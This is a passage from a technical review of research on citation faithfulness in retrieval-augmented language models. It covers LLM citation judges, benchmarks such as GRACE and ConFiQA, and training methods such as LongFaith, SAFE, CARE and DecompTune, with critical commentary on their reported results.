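Entailment models are still in use, and *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a risk of circularity in its own evaluation. The same entailment model finds the source text behind a citation and scores the support, so a mistake in the search can carry over into the score. The paper studies systems that condense passages before the language model reads them. It scores each citation against both the condensed text and the original, because a claim can agree with the condensed text even when the evaluation finds no support for it in the original.

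Most recent evaluations use a general-purpose language model as the judge. It can follow detailed instructions and explain its verdict, but *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists several weaknesses: a preference for the judge's own writing, sensitivity to irrelevant features such as length, and inconsistent verdicts.

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such judges on 624 pairs of a claim and its citation. The pairs came from a report on 25 topics into which the researchers had planted factual errors and misleading sources. One altered claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum and cites a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite one. A test of relevance alone would miss this error because the textbook is relevant to the claim.

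The judges' F1 scores for factual support ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, and the differences were within the margin of error. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.75, and GPT-5-mini scored 0.71 at less than a twentieth of the cost. Both models helped produce the reference labels, which a human reviewer then checked, so their scores may be somewhat inflated.

Judges with similar F1 scores differed considerably in leniency. Suppose that 20 of 100 claims are supported. A strict judge that accepts 12 of them and nothing else has an F1 of 0.75. A lenient judge that accepts 18 of them along with 10 unsupported claims has the same F1. In training, the lenient judge would reward a model for unsupported claims, and the strict one would often fail to reward it for supported ones.

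Hwang and colleagues found that a judge based on Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human experts 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim, and 75% of the time on which citations supported it. When they disagreed, the model was usually more lenient. Human annotators also vary in strictness. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three model judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with another on 80% to 90%. The annotators worked on different samples, but some of the gap came from borderline claims that the second annotator accepted and GPT-5.2 rejected.

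Before judging support, an evaluator has to decide which sentences need a source. Evaluators also make mistakes in this decision, and each mistake changes the denominator of citation recall. On REVEAL, none of the language models reached a macro-F1 of 65 when classifying steps as attribution or inference. Wan and colleagues asked newer models to pick out the checkable sentences in answers about videos. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on checkable and uncheckable sentences) of 84%.

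### The GRACE benchmark

*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) presents a benchmark in which the models, unlike those in REVEAL, have access to the documents while they reason. The models were prompted to use only the supplied references and to cite them at the end of each step, but they could omit the citation if they had deduced the step from earlier ones.

Ten models wrote about 160,000 traces with more than 640,000 steps. Eight were open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the others were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The questions came from two multi-hop datasets, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultihopQA, and two logic datasets, ReClor and LogiQA. The logic questions come from admission tests and civil service exams and require deductions from a short text. Pham and colleagues discarded more than half of these logic questions, mostly because they ask about facts outside the text, such as which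 new finding would weaken an argument.

A step counts as faithful if each of its claims appears in the references or follows validly from them, so a step fails if it includes a correct fact that comes only from the model's memory. The judges compare the step with all the references, and their instructions don't mention the citations, so a step that cites the wrong passage number can still pass.

To find out what kinds of errors occur, Pham and colleagues had the model Qwen3.5-27B write free-form criticisms of a sample of steps. It flagged more than 30,000 steps. A clustering program sorted most of these criticisms into 138 groups, which the researchers merged into eight categories.

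| Category | Example from a trace |
|---|---|
| *Errors in handling evidence* | |
| Groundedness violation | The director Mario Bava died in Rome, because his film is Italian and the only embassy in the passages is in Rome. |
| Contradiction | The Russians won the Battle of Borodino. (The passage says the French did.) |
| Confusion | Finland uses the term "hogeschool". (The passage gives this as the Dutch and Belgian term.) |
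| Evidence neglect | The references don't say when the Circus Maximus was built. (One of them does.) |
| *Errors in inference* | |
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to have influence, so an inability to unite is necessary for influence. |
| Wrong argument reading | Napoleon belonged to the alliance that was fighting him. |
| Rule violation | Berto goes to Canada. (The puzzle rules this out.) |
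| Overreaching claim | "Almost all" advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas, so every advance does. |

The researchers repeated the whole process with Gemma-4-31B, a model from another family, and arrived at the same eight categories. The frequency of some categories differed between the two models. When the researchers sorted Gemma's criticisms into the original categories, reversed reasoning made up about 13% of the inference errors, compared with 26% for Qwen.

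Three open models then judged every step using the finished categories. All three agreed on whether the step was faithful for 79.2% of steps, and on the category for 62.1%. Two of the models belong to the same Qwen3.5 family, so agreement among the three is weaker evidence than it would be if they were unrelated. The training set contains 6,915 traces drawn from those on which the judges agreed.

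The test set contains 437 traces, with 2,044 steps, drawn from those on which the model judges disagreed. Two human annotators independently labelled every step of each trace, and a fifth person settled their disagreements. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.82 for faithfulness and 0.75 for the category. REVEAL's annotators agreed much less, although the two benchmarks use different statistics. GRACE also asked for a simpler verdict, and its annotators could first set aside traces that didn't suit the task. Even so, they agreed this well on traces where the model judges had not, which suggests that many of the judges' disagreements came from model error rather than real ambiguity.

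In the test set, 44.0% of steps were unfaithful for MuSiQue, 49.0% for 2WikiMultihopQA, 29.4% for LogiQA and 30.8% for ReClor. Pham and colleagues deliberately chose traces on which the judges disagreed, so these rates are not typical. The comparison between models may be more informative. The open models with 27 to 35 billion parameters averaged 23.8% unfaithful steps, and those with 7 to 14 billion averaged 43.7%. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, at 58.1%.

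Of the test traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. One question asks for the main airport in the city where the footballer Daniel Majstorović's team has its headquarters. The model correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda, but it added from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm, which is true but isn't in any of the passages. In another trace, the model misread a definition of fraud in its first step, noticed the mistake in its second and chose the right option. The first step still counts as unfaithful because the benchmark ignores later corrections. The 49.5% also depends on how the researchers chose the traces. Blatant errors, on which the judges would have agreed, are probably rare in the test set, and subtle errors may be less likely to lead to a wrong answer.

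Pham and colleagues then tested how well models find the unfaithful steps. Each model received the references, the question, the full trace and the error categories. In the table below, the first column gives the average F1 score for the two multi-hop datasets, and the second gives the average for the two logic datasets. The last column shows how well the model named the type of error.

| Model | Evidence questions | Logic questions | Error category |
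|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3 | 83.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.5 | 75.6 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.3 | 77.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.9 | 51.4 | 35.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2 | 40.0 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on GRACE | 77.3 | 65.1 | 61.2 |

REVEAL's finding that verifiers are weakest on inference no longer holds for every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on the logic questions than on the evidence questions, and Gemma-4-31B did about equally well on both. The small Qwen3 models are still weaker on logic. Training on GRACE's labels brought the 8-billion-parameter model close to the large ones on evidence, though not on logic. Pham and colleagues also used a model trained on these labels to supply rewards in reinforcement learning.

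The instructions also made a large difference. Without the list of error categories, Gemma-4-31B's average F1 fell from 77.5 to 68.8, a drop more than twice the gap between that model and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Gemma judged the steps one at a time, without seeing the later ones, its F1 fell to 67.3, but Qwen3.5-27B did slightly better that way.

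## Training models to cite numbered passages at each step

A passage number is the cheapest kind of provenance tag, but it reveals nothing about what the passage contains, so a model can attach a plausible one to almost any sentence. (A quoted span makes this harder, at the price of a longer trace.)

### Going through the passages first

Berchansky, Fleischer and colleagues (2024), in *CoTAR*, kept the citations in the final answer but had the model work through its passages first. Models often draw on only a narrow part of the input or cite more passages than they need, and the researchers wanted to fix both faults. The prompt asked for one of three kinds of preparation. With span guidance, the model copied out the relevant words from each passage. With sentence guidance, it wrote a short summary of how each passage answers the question. With passage guidance, it only named the relevant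 passages. The answer then cited spans, sentences or passages, and the researchers tried every combination of guidance and citation type.

The table gives GPT-4's average citation quality on QuoteSum, a dataset of human-written answers that partly copy their sources. The average for span citations includes an extra measure, so scores can be compared only within a row.

| Citations in the answer | No preparation | Span guidance | Sentence guidance | Passage guidance |
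|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spans | 77.8 | 81.9 | 77.8 | 80.6 |
| Sentences | 75.8 | 76.9 | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| Passages | 68.3 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 67.7 |

Guidance helped when it matched the form of the citation, but it made no difference to citations of whole passages. Berchansky and colleagues suspect that citing whole passages gains less from guidance because the task is so broad. Better citations did not reliably come with fewer hallucinations in this experiment, as measured by a classifier that predicts whether two texts are factually consistent. For span citations, the classifier's score was highest without guidance (67.6, against about 66.9 for each kind of guidance). For sentence citations, sentence guidance raised the score from 62.5 to 64.6, while the other two kinds lowered it slightly.

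Berchansky and colleagues also fine-tuned two smaller models. With sentence guidance, Flan-T5 XXL's citation quality for sentences rose from 71.4 to 79.7, just above GPT-4's best. Mistral 7B's rose only from 72.7 to 73.4 on the same task. Both models are now old, but later training methods still put sources before the answer.

### Writing the traces from the answer backwards

Fine-tuning a model to cite inside its reasoning takes thousands of cited traces, and a model that writes them unaided will make mistakes. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *LONGFAITH*, avoid most of these mistakes by letting the writer see the answer:

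1. Take a question from MuSiQue, with its correct answer and its supporting paragraphs.
2. Give all three to a language model and ask it to reason step by step, citing the documents as [1], [2] and so on. The model doesn't see the distractors.
3. Pair the finished trace with the question and all 20 paragraphs, and fine-tune a second model to write that trace from the longer input.

The second model therefore has to find the passages that the first one was given. No verifier or human reads the traces. Yang and colleagues rightly count this as a saving, but a trace with a correct answer and the right passages can still attach a citation number to the wrong sentence. The first model also knew what conclusion it had to reach when it wrote the traces, so they contain none of the false starts of ordinary reasoning, and a model trained on them learns what a finished justification looks like.

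A second dataset serves for preference optimisation, a kind of training that shows the model two traces for the same question and makes the chosen one more probable relative to the rejected one. The chosen trace is always the one described above. The rejected traces come from the same writer with something missing:

| Trace | Asked to cite | Saw the correct answer | Saw documents | What can go wrong |
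|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Yes | Yes | Supporting ones only | |
| Rejected: unverified | Yes | No | All 20 | It may reach a wrong answer |
| Rejected: uncited | No | Yes | Supporting ones only | A reader can't trace the steps |
| Rejected: no context | No | Yes | None | It argues from parametric knowledge |

For the George Mills question, an unverified trace might cite both passages and still give Deptford Creek as the answer. An uncited trace would state the same two facts as the chosen trace but omit the passage numbers. A trace written without context might say that Mills came from London and that London is on the Thames, a reasonable argument but not one found in the passages.

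The uncited traces differ from the chosen ones only in the request for citations, so the method tests fairly directly what citations contribute. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 2,000 examples per dataset, written by Qwen2.5-7B, and measured how often the final answer exactly matched the correct one on three test sets of 500 questions each.

| Training | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA |
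|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary step-by-step prompt | 11.0 | 29.0 | 17.4 |
| None, prompt that asks for citations | 19.0 | 39.2 | 30.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the chosen traces | 40.6 | 55.4 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuning on uncited traces | 40.2 | 51.8 | 52.0 |
| Fine-tuning on unverified traces | 30.4 | 55.8 | 56.6 |
| Fine-tuning on no-context traces | 20.0 | 55.8 | 47.4 |
| Preference training, rejecting only uncited traces | 43.6 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
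| Preference training, rejecting all three kinds | 46.6 | 59.0 | 58.6 |

Leaving the citations out of the fine-tuning data lowered scores by 0.4, 3.6 and 1.6 points. On 500 questions that is 2, 18 and 8 answers, and a single score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points. Leaving out the correct answers or the documents lowered the MuSiQue score far more. The effect on the other two datasets was uneven, partly because of a difference in answer format. MuSiQue's answers are names of people, places and things, so a model trained on its verified traces replied "India" instead of the expected "yes" when asked whether two directors came from the same country.

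Preference training with only uncited traces as the rejected examples did better than fine-tuning on two datasets and worse on the third. Rejecting only unverified traces, whose writer was also asked to cite, produced similar gains, so the preference results don't isolate the effect of citation either.

Much of the gain from the untrained model to the trained ones also comes from format. Exact match scores only the text after "The answer is", and an untrained model often words its conclusion differently. A looser measure counts a response as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it. The untrained model under the citing prompt scored 64.2% on MuSiQue, 86.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 76.6% on HotpotQA by this measure. After fine-tuning on traces written by GPT-4o mini, the scores were 62.8%, 85.6% and 80.8%. This measure is too loose, since a rambling response can mention the right answer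 and then choose another, but the results suggest that the training mainly taught the model to commit to one answer.

Yang and colleagues found that, among the models they trained, those whose cited passage numbers matched the supporting facts more closely also answered more questions correctly. The models differed in the amount of training data and the training method, so more or better training could have raised both scores without either causing the other.

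### Checking each step as it appears

A model fine-tuned on clean traces gets no help when it makes a mistake of its own. Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, leave the model that reasons (the generator) untrained and train a verifier to read each step before the next one. The generator has to write steps of a fixed kind, and to label each with its type:

- An attribution step states one fact from one passage and names the passage.
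- A logical step performs one comparison, calculation or inference on earlier steps and brings in nothing new.
- A final answer step contains only the answer.

In this format the Mills trace would read:

> Step 1. According to Passage 1, George Mills was born in Deptford. *(Attribution)*
>
> Step 2. According to Passage 2, Deptford lies on the south bank of the River Thames. *(Attribution)*
>
> Step 3. The body of water near George Mills' birthplace is the River Thames. *(Logical)*
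>
> Step 4. River Thames *(Final answer)*

The types are close to the ones REVEAL's annotators assigned by hand, but here the model assigns them. Each step should also correspond to a single fact triple, that is, two entities and the relation between them, such as (George Mills, born in, Deptford). The passages have to support both entities and the relation. A sentence saying that Deptford is on the Thames and had a royal dockyard would need two triples, so the generator would have to split it into two steps, and the verifier could then accept one and reject the other.

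Reasoning proceeds in a loop:

1. The generator writes one step.
2. The verifier reads the question, the passages and the trace so far. It returns an error type or "no error", a diagnosis in plain language, and guidance on what to write next.
3. If there is an error, the generator revises the step, with at most three retries. Otherwise it goes on to the next.
4. The loop ends with a final answer or after ten steps.

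One question is whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. Passage 1 describes Eden, a community in the state of New York, and Passage 10 describes Lake Eden, which is in Alberta, Canada. The generator wrote that, according to Passage 1, Lake Eden is in New York. The same model found no error when it checked this step. SAFE's verifier labelled the step contradictory and instructed the generator to place Lake Eden in Alberta, based on Passage 10. A quick human check might also have missed the error, because the step cited a real passage that mentions New York.

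#### Error categories

The verifier has ten error types in four categories.

| Category | Error types |
|---|---|
| Procedural | *Overthinking*: carrying on after reaching the answer. *Inefficiency*: a step that states no fact and draws no conclusion. *Off-topic*: facts that don't lead towards the answer. *Redundancy*: repeating an earlier step. |
| Attribution | *Unsupported*: an entity or relation that is absent from the evidence. *Premature attribution*: skipping a link. *Information miss*: overlooking a fact that is there. *Contradictory*: conflicting with the evidence. |
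| Logical | *Logical fallacy*: a conclusion that doesn't follow from the facts already extracted. |
| Final answer | *Wrong conclusion*: an answer that the trace doesn't lead to. |

SAFE's verifier looks for procedural errors first, then for the others in the order of the table. Premature attribution is the least obvious type. In one example, the task was to identify which of two films had the director who died earlier. The first step correctly stated when Chester Withey died and cited the right passage, but the model hadn't yet established that Withey directed one of the films. A support score would have rated this step as fully supported. When the model checked its own steps, it continued from there and answered with Withey's name instead of the film's title. SAFE's verifier sent it back to establish the missing link.

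#### Training data for the verifier

To teach these distinctions, Kwon and colleagues needed traces with known errors. They began by removing questions whose evidence doesn't lead to the answer. gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, extracted fact triples from the supporting passages, checked up to two more times for any it had missed, and merged different names for the same thing. It then searched for a path of triples from the question to the answer. Kwon and colleagues removed the questions for which it found no path, which ranged from 2.6% of HotpotQA's training questions to 14.2% of MuSiQue's validation questions.

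Some of the removed questions are defective. The dataset's answer to one is Lebanon, but the passage calls the film's director Palestinian. Another depends on Lauren Bacall's marriage to Humphrey Bogart, which isn't in its passages. The filter also discarded sound questions, including a simple comparison of two directors' ages. It still seems useful for training, because average accuracy fell from 85.6% to 83.0% when the researchers put about 5,300 examples from removed questions back into the verifier's training data.

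The researchers built about 3,900 sound traces from the remaining questions. The large model then inserted errors into traces, one kind at a time, and recorded each error's type, a diagnosis and a correction, which gave about 7,600 more examples. Artificial mistakes may not resemble real ones, so the researchers trained a first verifier, looked at where it failed (on similar names and comparisons of numbers, for instance), and added 848 hard cases of those kinds. Adding these cases raised average accuracy from 82.7% to 85.6%. The finished verifier is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B.

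#### Results

Five generators with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered 1,000 questions from each dataset, with ten passages per question. The figures are percentages of correct answers, averaged over the generators.

| | 2WikiMultihopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verification | 80.8 | 85.5 | 63.9 | 76.7 |
| Generator checks itself | 78.6 | 83.7 | 63.3 | 75.2 |
| SAFE | 90.8 | 90.3 | 75.6 | 85.6 |

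Because gpt-oss-120b had filtered the questions and produced the verifier's training data as well as judging the answers, Kwon and colleagues repeated the marking with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. SAFE still scored well ahead, at about 85% against 73% without verification. Self-checking looked worse under the second judge. With the first judge, it raised the score of one generator, Llama 3.1 8B, from 66.6% to 74.3%, but with the second it lowered that generator's score from 63.8% to 56.2%.

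The gain of about 9 points is hard to interpret. All three arms, including the unverified one, wrote one atomic, typed step at a time. Without a free-form chain-of-thought arm, the table can't show whether typed and cited steps are better than ordinary ones. The test questions had also passed the filter, which favours a method that looks for a path of explicit facts. The outcome measured was answer accuracy, not the share of unsupported steps. Procedural errors, mainly redundant and off-topic steps, made up 64.1% of what the verifier flagged, so many of its interventions had little to do with unsupported claims.

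The guidance probably accounts for much of the improvement. The three generators tested this way averaged 77.9% to 84.3% with only a diagnosis and 85.4% to 85.9% with only guidance, which is nearly the same as with both. Guidance often contains the missing fact, as it did for Lake Eden, and even after a valid step it includes the next thing to do. With SAFE, all five generators finish between 84% and 86%, although they start anywhere from 67% to 81%. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the gain comes from verification and not from any one generator. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that a verifier trained on these three datasets is steering weaker models to answers it could largely find by itself. Testing the trained verifier alone on the same questions would help show which explanation is right.

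Stronger generators gained less. On 100 questions per dataset, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rose from 85.0% to 88.0% and GPT-5.4 mini from 86.7% to 90.0%, gains of nine and ten questions out of 300. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.4 mini fell from 82% to 80%. An 8-billion-parameter verifier can evidently still catch some errors that these models miss, but the sample is too small to estimate how many.

In a variant for incomplete evidence, the researchers withheld one of the necessary passages and trained the verifier to write a search query when it detected the gap. Adding the three best search results raised accuracy from 44.9% to 85.8% over 900 runs. A large gain was to be expected because the baseline answered from the incomplete passages, but the verifier still had to identify what was missing. SAFE makes up to about 15 model calls per question at its normal level of accuracy, though most of the text in those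 calls is repeated, so the system can reuse earlier computation for 89% of it.

### Passages that disagree

The datasets so far were built on the assumption that the right passages agree and contain the answer, but search results often conflict or lack the answer. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, train models to judge every passage before deciding whether to answer. In its trace, the model gives each numbered document a verdict (supports, partially supports or irrelevant), a key fact and a rough label for the quality of the source. It then classifies the documents as a group by whether they agree, complement each other, express conflicting opinions, include outdated information or include misinformation. After the trace, the model either writes an answer with document numbers in its sentences or declines with a fixed phrase.

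A panel of language models labelled the training examples. On a sample of 100 documents, the panel's verdict matched the majority of three human reviewers 92% of the time. Mishra and colleagues used 862 of the examples to fine-tune four open models, three with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They tested the models on 736 new questions, including 128 for which the documents were insufficient and the correct response was to decline. They used prompts of three lengths with each model. The longest, at 1,965 words, explains the whole procedure, and the shortest, at 40 words, contains only an instruction to answer from the evidence, or to give no answer if the evidence is lacking.

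The table shows the range across the four models. Grounding is the share of claims that the answer attributes to a suitable document that supports them. Among questions with a single correct answer, answer recall is roughly the share where the model gives that answer as its own conclusion.

| Measure | Prompt | Untuned | Trained on traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for declining to answer | Long | 0.26–0.43 | 0.83–0.93 |
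| | Short | 0–0.03 | 0.84–0.93 |
| Grounding | Long | 0.62–0.85 | 0.80–0.85 |
| | Short | 0.03–0.11 | 0.79–0.86 |
| Answer recall | Long | 0.56–0.73 | 0.64–0.75 |
| | Short | 0.70–0.77 | 0.63–0.74 |

Training had its clearest effect on refusals. Trained models declined 90% to 100% of the questions they should have declined and 1% to 12% of those they could have answered, depending on the model and the group of questions. Answers didn't become reliably more accurate. Recall rose in seven of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, which is consistent with chance. Under the short prompt, it fell for three of the four models.

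The untuned models score close to zero on grounding under the short prompt, but most of their gap with the trained models probably reflects missing citations rather than invented facts. The short prompt never mentions citations, and a claim without one counts as ungrounded even if the documents support it. When the prompt explained the format, the largest untuned model scored slightly higher than its trained version (0.85 against 0.81). The benefit of training here is that the models cite passages without instructions.

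The separate citation scores support this reading. On average across the twelve combinations, the share of supported claims with at least one citation rose by 36 percentage points, while citation precision stayed the same. Under the short prompt, the untuned models had higher precision than the tuned models (0.74 to 0.87 against 0.71 to 0.80), but they cited a source for only 4% to 14% of supported claims. The Mills trace with a single tag showed the same effect.

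To find out whether the trace itself matters, Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two of the models on the answers alone, with the document verdicts and the classification removed. Under the short prompt, the trace-trained versions did better on every measure:

| Measure (%) | Llama 3.1 8B, answers only | Llama 3.1 8B, traces | Qwen2.5-7B, answers only | Qwen2.5-7B, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 for declining | 79.6 | 93.4 | 74.3 | 88.1 |
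| Grounding | 71.8 | 85.7 | 68.3 | 83.8 |
| Answer recall | 69.6 | 71.4 | 61.3 | 68.6 |

This supports writing out the evidence more strongly than any of LongFaith's ablations do, because the answer-only models had also learned to cite. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since the trace-trained models saw 27 or 48 extra source examples and also practised the document verdicts and the classification as separate exercises. Some of the benefit could come from those exercises rather than from writing a trace when answering. Writing the trace also makes outputs about ten times as long.

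In another experiment, the trained models were given correct document notes in their prompts. Grounding rose in all twelve combinations, by 4.7 points on average, and the models' decisions about whether to answer hardly changed. The models' own verdicts on individual documents matched the panel's in 74% to 87% of cases, so misjudging documents seems to make them miss some correct citations.

### Attributing an answer that already exists

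All these methods ask the model to cite while it works, whereas DecompTune starts from a finished answer, which may come from any system, and looks for the sentences that support it. In *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models*, Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues (2025) argue that this takes reasoning as well as search. For example, if the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, no single sentence supports the answer "Yes, both were American". The model first has to break the answer into two units, that Derrickson is an American director and that Wood was an American filmmaker, and then find a source for each. It cites each source by copying the supporting sentence word for word, without a passage number.

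Even without training, breaking up the answer raised GPT-4.1 mini's F1 for finding the marked sentences from 0.70 to 0.80 on MuSiQue and from 0.61 to 0.75 on HotpotQA. On Qasper, a set of questions about research papers, F1 fell slightly.

Balasubramaniam and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 90,000 examples and continued with GRPO. One reward was for following the format, one for citing sentences that really occur in the document, and one for citing the right ones. The third has the form

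- accuracy reward = correct citations ÷ (0.25 × citations made + 0.75 × citations marked in the dataset)

The uneven weights favour recall, whereas weights of 0.5 and 0.5 would give ordinary F1. Suppose an answer has two marked sentences. Citing only one of them scores 1 ÷ (0.25 + 1.5) = 0.57, while citing both along with two irrelevant sentences scores 2 ÷ (1 + 1.5) = 0.80. Ordinary F1 would be 0.67 in both cases.

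For the 7-billion-parameter model, average F1 over four datasets was 0.407 before training, 0.404 after fine-tuning and 0.642 after reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.608. The untrained model needed several calls per answer to reach its score, which the fine-tuned model roughly matched with a single call. But the fine-tuned model still cited too little, with a recall of 0.30, which reinforcement learning raised to 0.62. Low recall may also hold back citation inside reasoning traces. When the researchers removed the reward for citing real sentences, the share of citations that matched the document word for word quickly fell.

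The trained 7-billion-parameter model did less well in an evaluation with GPT-4.1 as judge. It matched GPT-4.1 mini on whether its citations together supported the answer, but it scored 0.71 on whether each citation was useful, against 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.

A system of this kind is easy to add to an existing product because it doesn't change the answers, but that also means it can't improve them. It reconstructs its units after the fact, so they may not match the steps the model took. For example, Derrickson's and Wood's nationalities justify the answer "yes", but Balasubramaniam and colleagues' method would find the same two sentences even if the original model had guessed.

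### Pointing to a place on a page

Citing passages by number requires text that has already been divided into passages. For long single documents, Yang and colleagues cut the text into 20 equal parts, which works for prose but would split a table or separate a chart from its caption. If the model reads images of pages, a tag can instead consist of a page number and the coordinates of a rectangle around the evidence. The reader then sees the evidence highlighted on the page, and the model doesn't have to copy any of it. A program can score the rectangle against one drawn by a person by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. A model that marks a whole ten-row table when the evidence is one row scores only 0.1, although the evidence is inside the rectangle. The score also doesn't measure whether the model read the evidence correctly, so a model that marks exactly the right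 row but misreads the figure in it still scores 1.

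## Training models to quote evidence while they reason

A language model generates each word from the text before it, including its own earlier output. A step that cites "passage 2" adds only a number to that text, and the passage itself may be tens of thousands of words back. Quoting the passage puts the evidence right before the conclusion that depends on it. A quotation could therefore affect what the model writes next more than a passage number, which is mostly a label. Quotations are also easy to check, because a program can search the passages for the same words.

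Models that copy more from their sources also seem to be more faithful to them. Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, compared six models' answers to 839 questions from RAGTruth, a dataset that labels unsupported content word by word. The models that copied more wrote less unsupported content, but six models are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. Long and colleagues then trained models to prefer answers with a lot of copying, and these models followed their documents more often. However, the preferred answers had also passed checks for faithfulness and ended with the correct answer, while some of the rejected ones ended with a wrong one, so copying may not account for all of the improvement.

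### Testing with altered facts

A model that quotes the right sentence may already have known the answer. Counterfactual tests get round this by changing the facts in the passages, so that memory gives one answer and the passages another. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, built one such test, ConFiQA, in four steps:

1. They took facts about well-known people and things from Wikidata, a public database, because models probably remember these.
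2. GPT-4 wrote a description of each subject that included the true fact.
3. A program replaced the key name in the description with another of the same type.
4. GPT-4 wrote a question whose answer depends on the altered fact.

In one example, the passages falsely describe the English footballer Bobby Moore as American and Željko Komšić as the president of the United States. The question asks for the head of state of Moore's country. A model answers Komšić if it follows the passages and Charles III if it relies on memory.

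ConFiQA has three parts with 6,000 questions each. Single-hop questions depend on one altered fact. Multi-hop questions follow a chain of two to four facts, one of which is altered, and multi-conflicts questions follow a chain in which every fact is altered. When Bi and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the single-hop part, it gave the remembered answer 56.7% of the time and the passage's answer 12.1% of the time. Newer and larger models tended to follow the passages less than older and smaller ones.

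The scoring favours models that repeat the passage's answer without questioning it. A response that gives this answer gets no credit if it also mentions the real one. A model therefore loses the point if it writes that the passage wrongly names Komšić and then gives the real answer, even though many users would prefer that response.

*CofCA* (Wu, Yang and Wang, 2024) applies the same idea to multi-hop questions about altered Wikipedia text. Models did much worse on the altered passages than on the originals, and often reached an answer without following the correct reasoning chain. CofCA scores each answer with F1, based on the words it shares with the expected answer. A low score could mean that the model answered from memory or that it misread a passage, whereas ConFiQA counts remembered answers separately. These scores cover only the final answer, so they miss unsupported claims in the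 middle of a trace.

### CARE: adding quotations to existing reasoning

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Context Fidelity via Native Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning*, call their method CARE. They made its training traces from HotpotQA questions:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reasoned through each question with the passages in front of it. The researchers kept the traces that reached the correct answer.
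2. A second model, DeepSeek-V3, inserted all the marked supporting sentences into the trace word for word, each before the conclusion that needs it. The researchers dropped any trace in which a sentence was missing.
3. A pair of markers around each inserted sentence labelled it as a quotation.

This gave 7,739 traces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek-R1 may have taken some correct answers from memory. In those cases, the quotation in the trace appears to lead to a conclusion that DeepSeek-R1 reached without it. A model trained on such traces still learns to write the quotation before the conclusion, so the quotation can influence the conclusion.

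After fine-tuning on these traces, the model goes through reinforcement learning with GRPO. This stage needs only questions and answers, without marked evidence:

- reward = 0.7 × answer F1 + 0.1 × format + 0.2 × retrieval

The model earns the retrieval reward if it uses the quotation markers and everything between them occurs in the input, whether or not the quotation helps answer the question. For the George Mills question, it could earn this reward by quoting the passage about Walker Pond in Massachusetts. Only the answer reward encourages useful quotations.

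The table shows F1 scores for Qwen2.5-7B at each stage of training. MultiFieldQA consists of questions about single documents.

| Training | MultiFieldQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue | CofCA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6 | 58.5 | 47.0 | 30.8 | 58.4 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | 42.2 | 47.1 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 59.2 | 48.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, no retrieval reward | 37.7 | 62.6 | 70.6 | 43.9 | 57.3 | 54.4 |
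| Retrieval reward added | 38.3 | 64.1 | 70.7 | 47.5 | 60.6 | 56.2 |
| Longer documents and answers added | 48.1 | 63.5 | 70.1 | 45.6 | 64.6 | 58.4 |

Adding the retrieval reward raised the average from 54.4 to 56.2, with most of the gain on MuSiQue and CofCA. On CofCA, the model scored 58.4 before training, 57.3 after reinforcement learning without this reward, and 60.6 with it. Differences of one or two points between training runs can be due to chance. Both models had also already learned to quote during fine-tuning, so the comparison measures only the effect of the reward. Measuring the effect of quoting would have required a model trained on the same traces without the inserted sentences.

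The gain over the untrained model is larger but harder to interpret. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B answered in about 6 to 25 tokens, which leaves no room for reasoning, while CARE wrote about 560 to 940, so much of the improvement could come from any reasoning, whether or not it quotes evidence. On CofCA, the full method added 13.7 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.2 for Qwen2.5-7B and 3.4 for Qwen2.5-14B, which started with the highest score.

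The retrieval reward encourages exact quotation during training, but nothing enforces it afterward. In one CARE trace, the text inside the quotation markers has "We Found Love" as "a song by" Rihanna, while the marked sentence in HotpotQA has "a song recorded by". The difference could come from a copying error or a different version of the article.

### RecaLLM: allowing only exact quotations

*RecaLLM* (Whitecross and Rahimi, 2026) found that models copy text less accurately after they have been reasoning. The test used long lists of entries, each pairing a numeric key, such as 2880, with a random string. In the direct version, the prompt gave the key and the model had to copy the matching string. In the reasoning version, the model first had to solve a math problem to find the key.

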